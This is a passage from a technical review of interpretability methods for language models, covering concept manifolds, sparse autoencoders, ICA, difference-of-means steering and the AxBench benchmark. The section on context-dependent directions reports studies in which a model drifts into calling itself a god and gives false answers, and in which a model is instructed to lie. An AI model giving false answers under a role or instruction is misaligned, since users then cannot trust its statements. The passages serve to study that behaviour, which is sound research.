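Some concepts have no single direction even when the network has room for one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied one concept at a time in template sentences and examined the activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation from the centre of one day's examples to the centre of the next day's changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

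When the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, their two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since the squares of the coordinates add up to a constant. ICA can find the plane of the circle because the excess kurtosis there is −1.5, far from the Gaussian value of 0. But it can't determine the axes within the plane, because the kurtosis is the same in every direction.

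Labels for Wednesday would determine the axes but would not isolate Wednesday from the other days. An output that is 1 on Wednesday is still 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday and −0.90 on Saturday and Sunday. Steering works even less well, because adding Wednesday's vector to a Thursday activation produces a point in a direction midway between the two days and 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day.

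SAEs can cover a curve with many latents, each responding to a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. They rebuilt each curve from a growing number of its best latents, and the reconstruction quality levelled off only when the number of latents was well over the number of dimensions the curve occupies. On the curve for calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, and others that tracked the decade.

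In their synthetic test, with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, SAEs represented each shape with a compact set of latents only when the number of active latents was close to the correct value of four. With fewer active latents, the shapes broke into unrelated pieces, and with more, redundant latents overlapped. A reserved latent would add one more detector to these. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts characters to decide where to break a line, also found that dictionary features split the model's curves into many small pieces. It adds that the discrete and continuous descriptions can sometimes be equivalent, in which case the pieces are inconvenient but not wrong.

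Other concepts need more than two dimensions. Positions on a sphere, for example, need at least three linear coordinates. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded the positions of objects in the night sky from open models with around 100 billion parameters. Predictions for objects left out of the fit were significant in all but one model. The best fits explained 65–85% of the variance, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for guessing.

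A natural response is to target a subspace, a block of several components that the constraint assigns to the concept together. For days, the reference would be two signals, the cosine and sine of each day's position on the circle. The fit would separate the block from the residual but not the components within the block from each other. This requires richer labels and a guess about the concept's shape. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) makes the guess explicit by finding a projection in which distances between activations match distances between labels. With latitude and longitude as labels, it recovered a map of cities. Researchers can then compare how well different shapes fit, but only the shapes they have thought to test.

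Giving each concept its own subspace is not enough if the concepts have curved representations that don't combine by addition. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how models represent two parameters, μ and σ, of a distribution. The best probe direction rotated as μ changed, so reading μ required at least two dimensions. Adding the effects of μ alone and σ alone also failed to predict the true activations for pairs of values.

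Nonlinear autoencoders relax the assumption further. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) fitted latents that respond to products of activation entries at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5. Five dimensions captured most of the composite latents well, and the autoencoders reconstructed activations better than one-dimensional decompositions. Dominant concepts were often roughly linear, but the structure around them was nonlinear. A linear target may therefore be a fair approximation for toxicity, even if its finer gradations are nonlinear. However, a composite latent has no single writing vector, which makes steering and erasure harder to define.

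To check for curvature, a user can split the positive examples by degree or kind, such as mild and severe toxicity, and compute a difference of means for each group. If the vectors point in clearly different directions, and differ more than vectors from random splits of the same size, one direction is not enough to represent the concept. For SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking at which latents are active together. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, joint activity statistics grouped the latents correctly, while cosines between decoder columns did not. They still consider this workaround unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

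### Directions that change with context

A reading vector fitted on short texts can reverse its meaning in a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions to tell factual answers from false ones, using Gemma 3 27B's activations at the answer, "Yes" or "No". The questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Some training examples followed a prompt declaring it "opposite day", so that the regressions could not simply track which answer the prompt called for.

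They then replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god. The regression still worked on general questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras and from 99% to 95% on general questions.

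Lampinen and colleagues think this reflects the role the model is playing rather than a change in its knowledge. When the model argued both sides of a debate, the scores switched back and forth, but stories framed as fiction changed them much less. They tested few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family hardly showed the effect. Still, they found cases where the same steering edit had opposite effects at different points in a conversation, which a fixed writing vector cannot explain.

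Directions also diverge from layer to layer. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the difference of means between true and false statements separately for prompts instructing the model to be honest and prompts instructing it to lie. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were nearly parallel when they first became distinct, perpendicular in the middle layers, and almost opposite by the late layers. This held across many wordings of the instruction. It also happened when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to lying. Copying the activity of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones produced both the rotation and the false answers, but the team does not conclude that one causes the other.

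Pooling contexts hides changes in a concept's writing vector. If the vector is a on most tokens and −a on a share p of them, the difference-of-means estimate is (1 − 2p)a. With a quarter of the tokens reversed, the estimate has half its proper length but the right direction, so comparing directions between random halves of the data does not reveal the reversal. If the two vectors are instead perpendicular, of equal length and equally common, the estimate lies 45 degrees from both.

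Fitting each layer and each kind of context separately avoids this averaging, but every fit then needs its own labels, and someone has to decide at run time which fit to use. Splitting the labels equally between two contexts also makes the sampling error of each direction about 1.4 times as large. A purely linear reading cannot switch the sign between contexts, however many labels it is fitted on, but a nonlinear encoder could if it used the context as well as the concept and was trained on both contexts.

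The most useful check is to measure accuracy separately in each context. If accuracy on a balanced test falls to 50% in long conversations, the signal has disappeared or moved to another direction. If it falls to 20%, the signal has reversed. The test must include questions related to the conversation, because general questions would have missed the effect in Gemma.

### Very large activations

Language models also produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest, mostly on the first token of a sequence (Vemula, 2026, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*). To test whether these are a side effect of using one stream for everything, Vemula gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The extreme values reappeared in that channel, which suggests that the network depends on them.

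Extreme activations on the first token can easily pull ICA away from the target concept. If texts are 1,000 tokens long and only the first token is extreme, the direction that marks it has a kurtosis of about 1,000. In the ICA-R example, the target had a kurtosis of 3 and a correlation of 0.5 with the reference. Under the rule that compares kurtosis times squared correlation, the search would move towards the start-token direction if that direction's correlation with the reference exceeded 0.027. Chance correlations are typically around 0.02 with 3,000 labelled tokens, which is close to that threshold.

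Extreme activation values can make an SAE's reconstruction score misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE for GPT-2 left 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, but 13.8% of the variance in what the paper calls content. The first figure is lower because the extreme values are easy to reconstruct and make up most of the total variance.

That SAE already divided each centred activation by its length, much as ICA Lens does, so normalising the input does not correct the score by itself. Normalising also requires storing one extra number per token to restore the length. Another option is to drop training tokens whose activations are more than ten times the median length, but this leaves the SAE untested on those tokens. A third is whitening, but the extreme tokens can dominate the covariance matrix it relies on. With any of these options, a histogram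 of activation lengths will show whether the problem exists, and reporting the error separately for ordinary tokens will show how well the method handles the text that people want to analyse.

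## What decomposition adds to simpler supervised methods

A difference of means takes almost no time to compute from a few hundred labelled examples of a concept. Constrained ICA and SAEs also need a large set of unlabelled activations and more computing power, and they rely on assumptions that often fail. For a concept that someone can already name, they are worth using only if they find a better direction or the separated residual is itself useful.

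### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They draw partly on an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on an SAE's latents did no better than one trained directly on Gemma 2 9B's activations, even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or noisy. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

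SAEs have done better on tasks where nobody could name the concept beforehand. Movva and colleagues used them to find which concepts in news headlines predict readers' engagement, and raters judged the resulting hypotheses more helpful than those from other methods. Lindsey and colleagues found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before a language model began a line of verse ending in that word. An unreliable latent does less harm in such work than it does as a detector or steering vector, because once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent.

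Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they cite increasingly positive results there. One possible reply to the case for simpler methods is that a labelled direction alone doesn't explain the side effects of steering along it. In the two-source example, steering along the confounded direction (1.3, 0.4) also changes s₂, but an analyst can't tell this from the vector alone. Multiplying the vector by the correct unmixing matrix gives (1, 0.5), or one unit of the named concept and half a unit of something else. The analyst could then read text in which the second source is strong and work out what it is. This reply is an inference from the algebra, and it depends on the decomposition being correct. An SAE with absorbed or merged latents could mislead the analyst about the side effects.

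### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built dictionaries from labels and used them to judge SAEs. Their main task was indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The heads detect the repeated name and suppress it, which leaves the other name as the answer.

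Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object (IO, here Mary), the subject (S, here John), and which of the two comes first (Pos). Each value of each attribute has its own feature, which is the mean activation for prompts with that value minus the overall mean:

u(IO = Mary) = E[x | IO = Mary] − E[x]

The reconstruction adds one feature per attribute to the overall mean:

x̂ = E[x] + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

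The dictionary is therefore a collection of differences of means, and everything else stays mixed in the reconstruction error. Confounding isn't a problem here because the three attributes vary independently in the prompts. For attributes that depend on each other, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the features together by least squares.

They tested the dictionaries in three ways:

- Sufficiency: they replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained.
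- Necessity: they replaced each activation with the overall mean plus the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction held everything relevant, this should do as much damage as using the mean alone.
- Editing: to change Mary to Anna, for example, they subtracted u(IO = Mary) and added u(IO = Anna). An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation from a prompt about Anna.

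The supervised dictionaries did well on all three when tested with a sentence template, names, objects and places that were absent from the training data. The choice of attributes was crucial. Describing prompts by their first, second and third names approximated the model's behaviour poorly, though it may seem just as natural. The method therefore also tests a hypothesis about which variables the network represents.

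An SAE's latents have no names, so the researchers chose which ones to swap in two ways. One used the labels to find latents that matched the old and new values. The other searched for the swap that brought the activation closest to the real target activation. This search favors SAEs, because someone steering a model usually doesn't have the target activation.

Accuracy alone could also reward a useless SAE. If an SAE had one latent for every combination of two names and an order, swapping a single latent would always give the right answer, but it would replace the whole content of the activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured the size of each edit. If latent i has strength fᵢ and decoder column uᵢ, and b is the decoder's bias, its share of the reconstruction is

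weightᵢ = fᵢuᵢ·(x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖²

The shares add up to 1, and an edit's size is the total share of the latents it removes.

When each edit removed one latent and added another, standard SAEs trained on the task's prompts did markedly worse than the supervised dictionaries. Gated and Top-K SAEs, two newer types, were competitive, especially when the search could use the target activation. The Top-K SAEs had three active latents to match the three attributes, and an analyst without the supervised dictionary might not have known to choose that number. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. So did an SAE whose decoder columns stayed at their random starting values, which shows that learning the directions mattered.

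Another test used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The prompts named an animal and a sport that a child loved, and ended with "loved both". After an edit with the supervised features, the model ranked the new animal above the five others in 73% of cases, compared with 77% when it received the real activation. Edits with SAEs trained on the model's general training text did worse than the supervised edit, even when they changed eight latents.

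### Concepts that an SAE misses or splits

One of GPT-2's attention heads represents both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either changes the output. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on this head with a wide range of settings. The best SAE had reasonably good latents for 85% of the indirect-object names, but none had them for more than 10% of the subject names. The supervised features for subjects were only slightly smaller in magnitude, on average, than those for indirect objects. When they subtracted part of the indirect-object features from the activations, latents for subjects began to appear.

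The same effect appeared in synthetic data built from known random vectors, where the two groups of features differed only in length. The SAEs easily learned accurate latents for the longer vectors but often missed the shorter ones, although the gap disappeared under a less strict standard of accuracy. This is a good reason to use labels, because a difference of means between labelled groups can find a concept that an SAE misses when it learns a slightly stronger one instead.

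SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more latents with no clear meaning. In synthetic data with two overlapping clusters, an SAE with 1,000 suitably random latents had a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster. More data would not fix this, because splitting gives a lower loss. A latent reserved for the concept might help, but Makelov and colleagues did not test SAEs trained with labels.

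### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 training texts per concept. It measured detection by AUROC on new texts. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table averages over two layers in each model.

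| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers much better. We would expect this if the probe gives a reading vector and the difference of means gives a writing vector. Using labels to choose the SAE latent brought its detection score close to the probe's but did not improve steering.

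ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single vector by training through the language model. It adds the vector to the activations in proportion to how strongly the text already activates it, and adjusts the vector to make responses about the concept more likely. It steers more than twice as well as the difference of means without separating the residual, so a better steering vector doesn't require a decomposition.

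The benchmark has some weaknesses. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so the detection task is fairly easy. In the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it. A difference of means could therefore capture the difference between the two models' writing styles as well as the concept, which may partly explain why it steers weakly. The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of SAE latents, and Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAEs' poor performance to the quality of those descriptions.

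Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that last point on Gemma 2 9B. They matched SAE latents to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts by checking how well the share of tokens on which a latent was active predicted each tag. They also filtered latents by a measure of their effect on the output, though dropping this filter changed little. For several of the site's forums, steering with the selected latents came close to LoRA's AxBench score but was still worse than prompting.

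The test used only the 50 best pairs of latents and tags for each forum, so it favoured concepts for which the SAE already had a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the original concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier. Someone who needs one particular concept may find no suitable latent. The labels here only select latents from a trained SAE, whereas G-SAE uses labels during training. On toxicity, G-SAE's lead over simple steering vectors was negligible.

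### A gender direction tested on new data

Fabien, a researcher at the organisation SaferAI, described another way to learn a direction through the model in a post on the Alignment Forum. The method uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". For a direction d of length one, it moves only the part along d from the first sentence's activation x_A into the second's, x_B:

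x′ = x_B + d(d·(x_A − x_B))

Training adjusts d until the model's predictions from x′ match those for the first sentence. If the sentences differ only in s₁, then x_A − x_B is a multiple of a₁, so the ideal d is the same writing vector that a difference of means would find.

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the learned direction worked on harder sentences than those in training, and on French ones. The weights of ordinary probes failed this kind of test. A similar attempt with left-wing and right-wing politics didn't work well and had side effects on the gender tests. Fabien suggests that the training set may have been too small or noisy, or that GPT-J may have no clear direction for this concept.

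Fabien later reported being less confident in the method after two further experiments. It worked much less well on web text in which a program had swapped the pronouns and names, whereas ablation (removal) based on the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. Optimisation may have fitted details of the short training sentences, which could explain the first result. ReFT-r1, which also learns through the model, beat the difference of means on new instructions after training on more varied text.

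### Three claims about a direction

These studies support three different claims about a direction, and each claim needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the label | Accuracy on held-out examples | Unseen contexts, word counts |
| Changing it changes behaviour | Output after an edit along the direction | Random directions with edits of equal size, unrelated tasks |
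| The model itself uses it | Removal, and replacement with values from matched prompts | The real activations from those prompts |

When the goal is prediction, the held-out text should come from new templates or sources, because the labels may be confounded with those in the training text. Comparison with a classifier trained only on word counts shows how much of the accuracy depends on the network's activations.

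Almost any large enough edit will change the output, so a test of behaviour should include an edit of the same length along a random direction. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels, recompute the difference of means and rescale it to that length. This favours directions in which activations vary most, as real concepts may, while random vectors are spread evenly over all directions. Length alone doesn't measure the damage an edit does. In AxBench, stronger edits consistently made responses less relevant to the instruction, so a fair comparison also looks at how strongly the concept appears at the same level of relevance. Fabien checked for side effects with questions about politics and general facts, because a direction that carried all the information in the activation would pass the swapping test perfectly.

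A direction can pass both of these tests even if the model doesn't use the concept. Suppose a later layer in the two-source example depends only on s₂, with weights (0, 1.25), and the analyst has the confounded direction (1.3, 0.4). The matching reading vector predicts the label well. Adding the direction raises the later layer's output by 0.5, and removing the component along it also changes the output, but both changes come through s₂. Pairs of inputs that differ only in s₁ would reveal the mistake, because the layer's output would be the same for both inputs in a pair.

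The editing test from Makelov and colleagues follows this logic by comparing each edited activation with the real activation from a prompt in which only one attribute has changed. Such prompts are easy to write for names but much harder for toxicity. A removal test can also miss a concept that the model uses. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, backup heads can take over when others stop working, so the researchers intervened on whole groups of heads at once.

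Researchers can test the method behind any of these claims on synthetic data with known sources, because they can compare the estimated reading and writing vectors with the correct ones. These tests can't show that a real network satisfies the method's assumptions.

### Comparing human-defined and SAE directions

An SAE might also spread a human-defined concept over several latents. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) measures this for image models. A concept cone is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding a dictionary's directions with non-negative coefficients. The human-defined directions are the weights of a concept bottleneck model trained on labelled concepts, such as the colours and shapes of birds.

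Coverage measures how much of the human-defined directions lies in the SAE's cone. For each human-defined direction vᵢ, the method finds the closest combination v̂ᵢ of SAE directions, with a penalty on using many of them, and then computes

coverage = Σᵢ‖v̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖vᵢ‖²

Other measures compare individual directions or the images that activate them, or test how well the SAE's latents together predict the bottleneck model's concept outputs (R²). The table compares trained Top-K SAEs with untrained, random ones on two image models.

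| Image model and data | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Random SAEs have much higher coverage because their directions are spread in all directions around the space. With twice as many random directions as dimensions, the ratio used here, there is an even chance that their cone fills the whole space (four directions in the plane, for example). High coverage is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. R² is more informative, but it also needs a random baseline, since random latents reach 0.85 on the bird data. Even a high R² doesn't show that any single latent matches a concept, because the prediction may combine many latents.

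The comparison also mixes reading vectors (the bottleneck model's weights) with writing vectors (the SAE's decoder directions). Suppose that the two sources in the running example are never negative, and that an SAE has learned a₁ and a₂ perfectly. The correct reading vector, (1, −0.75), equals 1.56a₁ − 0.94a₂, which lies outside the SAE's cone because one weight is negative. The closest point in the cone is a₁, so coverage without the penalty is 0.64 even though both methods are exactly right. Converting the bottleneck model's weights with the pattern formula first would give a fairer comparison.

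Rocchi and colleagues treat the human-defined concepts as a partial reference, since an SAE may find real features that nobody labelled. Their measures can show whether an SAE represents the labelled concepts and which training settings help, but only if all are considered together. None of the measures involves changing an activation, so they provide no evidence about whether the image model uses these directions.
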